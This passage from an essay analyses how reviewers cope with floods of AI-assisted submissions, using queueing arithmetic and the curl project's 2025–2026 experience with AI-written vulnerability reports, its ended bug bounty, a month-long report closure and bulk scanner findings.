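Even when a rule requires people to review everything, overloaded reviewers will skim some items, approve them unread or leave them waiting. With a planned bypass, the items that go unreviewed are at least those where skipping review should do the least harm. A bypass may also improve the remaining reviews. People who rarely find an error tend to stop looking, and a bypass removes good drafts, so the reviewer finds errors more often. A screen makes errors rarer by removing bad drafts. In Lin and Zhang's example, the reviewer then approves 91%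 of what arrives instead of 70%.

Naito counters that a language model that checks AI output can also be wrong, so somebody has to check the checker. If the person accountable for the result approves it on the basis of an untested checker, they certify something that no one has reviewed. A blind spot in the software would also let through every error of the same kind, whereas ten human reviewers would probably not all miss it.

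Adams and colleagues acknowledge that human review also spreads knowledge of the code among engineers, and that automation reduces this. They say the trade-off is favourable so far because RADAR's changes differ from those that people usually review, but that it could become less so as more changes bypass human review.

Naito would keep human review and limit how much work enters the queue. Naito's argument covers fields such as patents and court filings, where errors can do severe harm, no mechanical test can establish correctness, a person or institution is accountable, and anyone may submit. Meta's code mostly comes from its own staff and tools, passes automated tests, and reaches users gradually, so engineers can often undo a bad change before it does much damage. I think the two positions conflict less than they seem to, because a bypass is much easier to defend where somebody will notice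 a fault soon after release and can reverse it, as is often the case with code but seldom with a payment.

Even then, a company needs to know what its bypass lets through. It can send a random sample of released items to a reviewer, which takes little time because the items are quick to review. In the example with 2-minute and 10-minute items, auditing 5% of the released ones would take 0.6% of the original reviewing time. If one released item in 1,000 is faulty and the company releases 10,000 a month, the audit will find about one fault every two months. It would reveal a sudden rise in errors fairly quickly but would probably miss a single disastrous one.

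## Open-source projects that closed the queue

Some open-source projects have done what Naito recommends and limited how much work reaches their reviewers. The best-documented case is curl, a free program and code library for transferring data over the internet. Its maintainers estimate that it has thirty billion installations. Anyone who thinks they have found a security flaw in curl can report it, and a team of seven decides whether the flaw is real.

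### How curl's reports changed

From 2019, curl paid people who reported real flaws. Daniel Stenberg, who founded curl and still leads it, writes in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) that it paid over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] November 28, 2025*, counted 86 reports in 2024 and 140 in the first eleven months of 2025. The confirmed share fell from almost 13% to below 6%, so the team had over 60% more reports to read but found at most 8 real flaws, compared with about 11 the year before. He classed 28 of the 140 as "AI slop", or worthless AI-written text, and suspected that AI had misled the people who sent many of the others.

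Stenberg (2025), in *Death by a thousand slops*, says three or four people each spend between half an hour and three hours on a report. Eight reports arrived in one week that July, which implies between 12 and 96 person-hours of work. Some team members have only about three hours a week for curl, so one bad report could take all of that time.

The payments ended on 31 January 2026, when curl also moved its reporting from HackerOne, a platform for vulnerability reports, to GitHub. Fewer reports came in at first, but Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] February 12, 2026* cautioned that the change of platform might be the reason. In March, curl returned to HackerOne, still without rewards. According to Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), by April curl was receiving about twice as many reports as in 2025, but slop was no longer a problem and the share of reports confirmed was back to 15–16%.

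It's hard to say what ending the payments achieved, since curl soon received more reports than it had when it paid for them. Stenberg suspected that the money attracted bad reports, but he also said that Ruby, Node and Rails paid for reports and saw no meaningful increase in 2025. Better AI tools probably explain the rise in quality. When a reader asked what curl had changed, Stenberg, posting as bagder, replied that "we changed nothing, the tooling changed".

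### When most of the reports are right

Better reports meant more work for the team, which can dismiss a false claim but must patch a real flaw, find out when it was introduced and publish an advisory. In May, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *The pressure* that the team was receiving more than one report per day, four to five times the 2024 rate. By November, the team had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year, about seven times as many as in all of 2024. Both the arrival rate and the average service time had probably risen.

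That month, curl also received 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email from OSS Scanner, an Anthropic service that searches open-source code for flaws. The project had asked to take part. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg says the maintainers confirmed 5 of the vulnerabilities and classed 36 as ordinary bugs, 3 as not bugs, and 1 as completely wrong. A perfect filter against worthless reports would have removed only 4 of the 45. When he wrote, 11 of the bugs still needed fixing.

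These figures come from one project, and curl had recently narrowed its definition of a vulnerability, which lowers the confirmed share. Still, poor quality can't explain most of that workload.

A filter helps more where slop is common. TechRadar's *AI is helping coders save time* reports a Linux Foundation study in which a quarter of pull requests were described as AI slop. Suppose a project with that mix receives 12 requests a day and can review 10. If all requests take equally long to review, removing the slop would leave 9 a day, and the queue would be stable. If slop takes half as long, it accounts for only a seventh of the work, and removing it would leave reviewers at 103% of capacity, so the queue would still grow.

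### An overload that lasts

Spare capacity eventually clears a short-lived backlog, such as the one after the power cut in San Francisco. The curl team also had a burst in May 2026, when it received 18 reports within 24 hours on a public holiday. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] May 18, 2026*, wrote four days later that the team had assessed most of them.

In a lasting overload, the team never gets a quiet period to catch up. If 12 reports arrive a day and the team can handle 10, the backlog grows steadily, as it did at the overloaded refund desk. After 60 days, 120 reports are waiting, and a new one will wait 12 days.

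Reviewing the reports in a different order doesn't help, because the team still finishes 10 a day and the backlog still grows by 2. The order only determines which reports wait. Suppose 3 of each day's reports are serious and the team always takes those first, without interrupting a review. With random arrivals and exponential service times, the average waits are:

| Reports per day | Order | Wait for serious reports | Wait for the others |
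|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | By arrival | 0.9 days | 0.9 days |
| 9 | Serious first | 0.13 days | 1.3 days |
| 12, after 60 days | By arrival | 12 days | 12 days |
| 12, after 60 days | Serious first | 0.14 days | 17 days |

When 12 reports arrive each day and 3 are serious, handling the serious ones first leaves time for only 7 of the other 9. Serious reports still get a quick answer as long as fewer than 10 of them arrive each day.

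At curl, security reports took priority over everything else. *What the bliss taught us* (Stenberg, 2026) describes maintainers who had stopped working on parts of the code they cared about, left proposed features waiting, and worked longer hours. In May, Stenberg said he was working more than ever, and his wife had raised concerns about it for the first time. The list of unanswered security reports therefore understated the overload, because the maintainers absorbed the rest by working evenings and putting off other work.

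Priority ordering also requires knowing which reports are serious before reviewing them. The sender's own rating is a poor guide. Stenberg says it is "basically unheard of" for a researcher to understate a problem, while many exaggerate. If senders rate every report as serious, the team again has to review them in order of arrival.

### A limit on open items

*The Final Bottleneck* (Ronacher, 2026) argues that only two things keep an overloaded system working: backpressure, which slows the source of the work, and load shedding, which drops some of it. Ronacher compares a longer list of open requests to a bigger bathtub, which still overflows if the tap stays on. His example is OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant that had more than 2,500 open pull requests in February 2026.

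One way to shed load is to refuse new items when a fixed number are already at the gate. Suppose a single reviewer can finish 10 items a day, 12 arrive at random, and the limit is 10, including the one under review. As in the derivation of the Erlang C formula, each number of items at the gate is ρ = 1.2 times as likely as the number before it, but the sequence now stops at 10. The weights run from 1 for an empty gate to 1.2¹⁰ = 6.19 for a full one, and they add up to 32.15. The gate is therefore full 6.19/32.15 = 19% of the time, and the same share of arrivals is refused. For any limit K and any ρ other than 1,

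share refused = ρ^K (1 − ρ) / (1 − ρ^(K+1))

The reviewer finishes the remaining 81% of arrivals, or 9.7 a day. An average of 6.7 items are at the gate, so by Little's law an accepted item spends 6.7/9.7 = 0.7 days there.

| Limit | Share refused | Finished per day | Mean time at the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25% | 9.0 | 0.3 days |
| 10 | 19% | 9.7 | 0.7 days |
| 20 | 17% | 9.96 | 1.6 days |
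| 50 | 16.7% | 10.0 | 4.5 days |
| None | 0% | 10 | grows without limit |

Each day 12 items arrive and the reviewer can finish only 10, so at least 2 a day must go unreviewed under any rule. A limit of 10 adds only 0.3 refusals a day to that minimum. Raising the limit to 50 avoids those extra refusals, but accepted items then spend more than six times as long at the gate.

A refused sender at least knows immediately that nobody will review the item. But if refused senders keep trying, the queue keeps growing outside the gate, where the project can't see it. Admission then depends on how often a sender retries, so software that retries every minute will get in ahead of a person who tries once a day.

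### A month without reports

Stenberg (2026) announced in *curl summer of bliss* that the curl project would accept no vulnerability reports from 1 July until the morning of 3 August 2026, except from customers with paid support contracts. The project also delayed its next release by two weeks to allow time for any backlog.

According to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] August 8, 2026*, only seven reports arrived in the first week of August, one of them a confirmed vulnerability of low severity. At the usual rate of more than one report a day, at least 33 would have arrived during the closure. If their senders had all waited, that week should have brought about 40.

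The closure seems to have prevented most of the reports instead of postponing them, although one week is a short test. Some senders may have given up or moved on to other projects. A general summer lull is a less likely explanation, because reports had hardly slowed at the other projects where Stenberg is on the security team.

The maintainers felt immediate relief, and Stenberg called the closure possibly their best decision in a long while. But they were still overloaded afterward. The October release fixed 22 vulnerabilities, one of high severity, and by late that month Stenberg described the key maintainers as strained and overloaded. In the example with 12 reports a day, closing for one month a year would remove about 8% of the reports, but keeping the queue stable requires removing more than 17%. If the reviewers also take that month off, the closure does not reduce the queue for the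 rest of the year.

The harm done by the closure is unknown, because nobody can count the flaws that went unreported or check whether attackers found them. No company bought a support contract to keep its access, and Stenberg concludes that commercial users were not worried. But he announced the closure only about two weeks in advance, which gave companies little time to sign one.

### Whom to refuse

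A limit rejects pull requests based on when they arrive, which is close to rejecting them at random. According to Ronacher, the Pi project, which develops an open-source coding agent, instead rejects by sender, automatically closing pull requests from anyone its maintainers don't already trust. He gives no figures on how many good changes the project loses this way.

To compare the two approaches, suppose 12 reports arrive a day. Known senders write 4, of which 30% are valid, and newcomers write 8, of which 7.5% are valid. Overall, 15% are valid, the same rate as at curl in April 2026.

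| Rule | Reports left to review per day | Valid reports lost | Newcomers' reports refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse a quarter at random | 9 | 25% | 25% |
| Refuse 3 a day from newcomers | 9 | 12.5% | 37.5% |
| Refuse all newcomers | 4 | 33% | 100% |

Refusing some newcomers loses half as many valid reports as refusing reports at random. Refusing all newcomers loses the most, because it turns away far more reports than necessary to relieve the overload. Refusing all newcomers may still suit maintainers who want to spend most of their time on their own work.

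How much a project loses by shutting out newcomers depends on what they send. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which casual contributors made up 49% of the contributors to popular GitHub projects but wrote only 1.7% of the commits. Those projects would therefore lose little code at first by refusing them, but they would also turn away future maintainers. The loss is more immediate for security reports. Stenberg says most reports to projects like curl come from people submitting there for the first time, so Pi's rule would block most of those reports.

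Newcomers may already be finding it harder to get code accepted. Rahman and colleagues cite a study by Afroz and others in which the merge rate of one-time contributors was 18% lower than the estimate of what it would otherwise have been. Worse submissions, stricter reviewers, or both could explain the difference.

Blocking individual senders works only if a new identity is hard to get. HackerOne lowers the reputation of people whose reports a project rejects, but Stenberg points out that they can open a new account. The 239 practitioners surveyed by Rahman and colleagues said that when they judge newcomers' AI-written requests, they put more weight on whether the person takes part in the review than on reputation alone. A reviewer could therefore ask a newcomer one question about the change and close the request if no answer comes. The survey covers only what reviewers say they do, so it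 doesn't show that this test works.

A fee would let senders decide whether a report is worth submitting. One reader of Stenberg's 2025 post proposed a refundable $25 fee. Under the old bounty, a confirmed flaw earned about $1,150 on average, assuming every one was paid for. A sender with a 5% chance of being right could expect to gain about $57 in rewards and lose $24 in fees, so they would still submit. The fee would have to exceed about $60 to make submitting unprofitable for that sender.

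Ending the bounty removes the $57 without anyone having to handle money. Stenberg objects to a fee because international payments and refunds create work, and because it would keep out some people who have found real flaws. A fee also works only if senders know how likely they are to be right, and he believes many people who send bad reports think they are helping.

Projects can also ask senders to do more of the work. Stenberg asks for a reproducer (a script that triggers the flaw), a patch and a short explanation written by a person. Somebody has to write the reproducer anyway, so this saves the team time. However, these requirements are becoming a weaker filter because AI can do much of the work. OSS Scanner supplied reproducers for its findings, and patches for many of them, but the curl team still decided that 40 of the 45 findings were not vulnerabilities.

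A project that refuses a valid report may still learn of the flaw, since people using similar AI tools often find the same one. If three people report a flaw independently and a project refuses a quarter of reports at random, the chance of refusing all three is under 2%. A rule that excludes newcomers would refuse all three if the project knew none of the reporters. Relying on duplicates is risky because attackers can use the same tools to find the flaw.

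### Sharing the work

Stenberg says the curl team considered dismissing all low-severity reports but decided that real ones would come back on appeal. Even a minor vulnerability normally gets a CVE, an identifier in a public catalogue, and the reporter can appeal if curl refuses to assign one.

Since 26 October 2026, curl has told people to post low- and medium-severity reports publicly on GitHub, so anyone can help assess and fix them. Over 90% of reports in recent years fell below high severity. The change could add capacity, but Stenberg accepts that it does not reduce the work per report and that attackers will learn of these flaws somewhat earlier.

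The 45 OSS Scanner findings were an early test. Stenberg posted them over several days to soften the effect on the team, and all of them soon had a first verdict, which he credits to the maintainers rather than outside volunteers. He also says the team now classes more of the far-fetched cases as ordinary bugs, so it doesn't have to write an advisory for each one.
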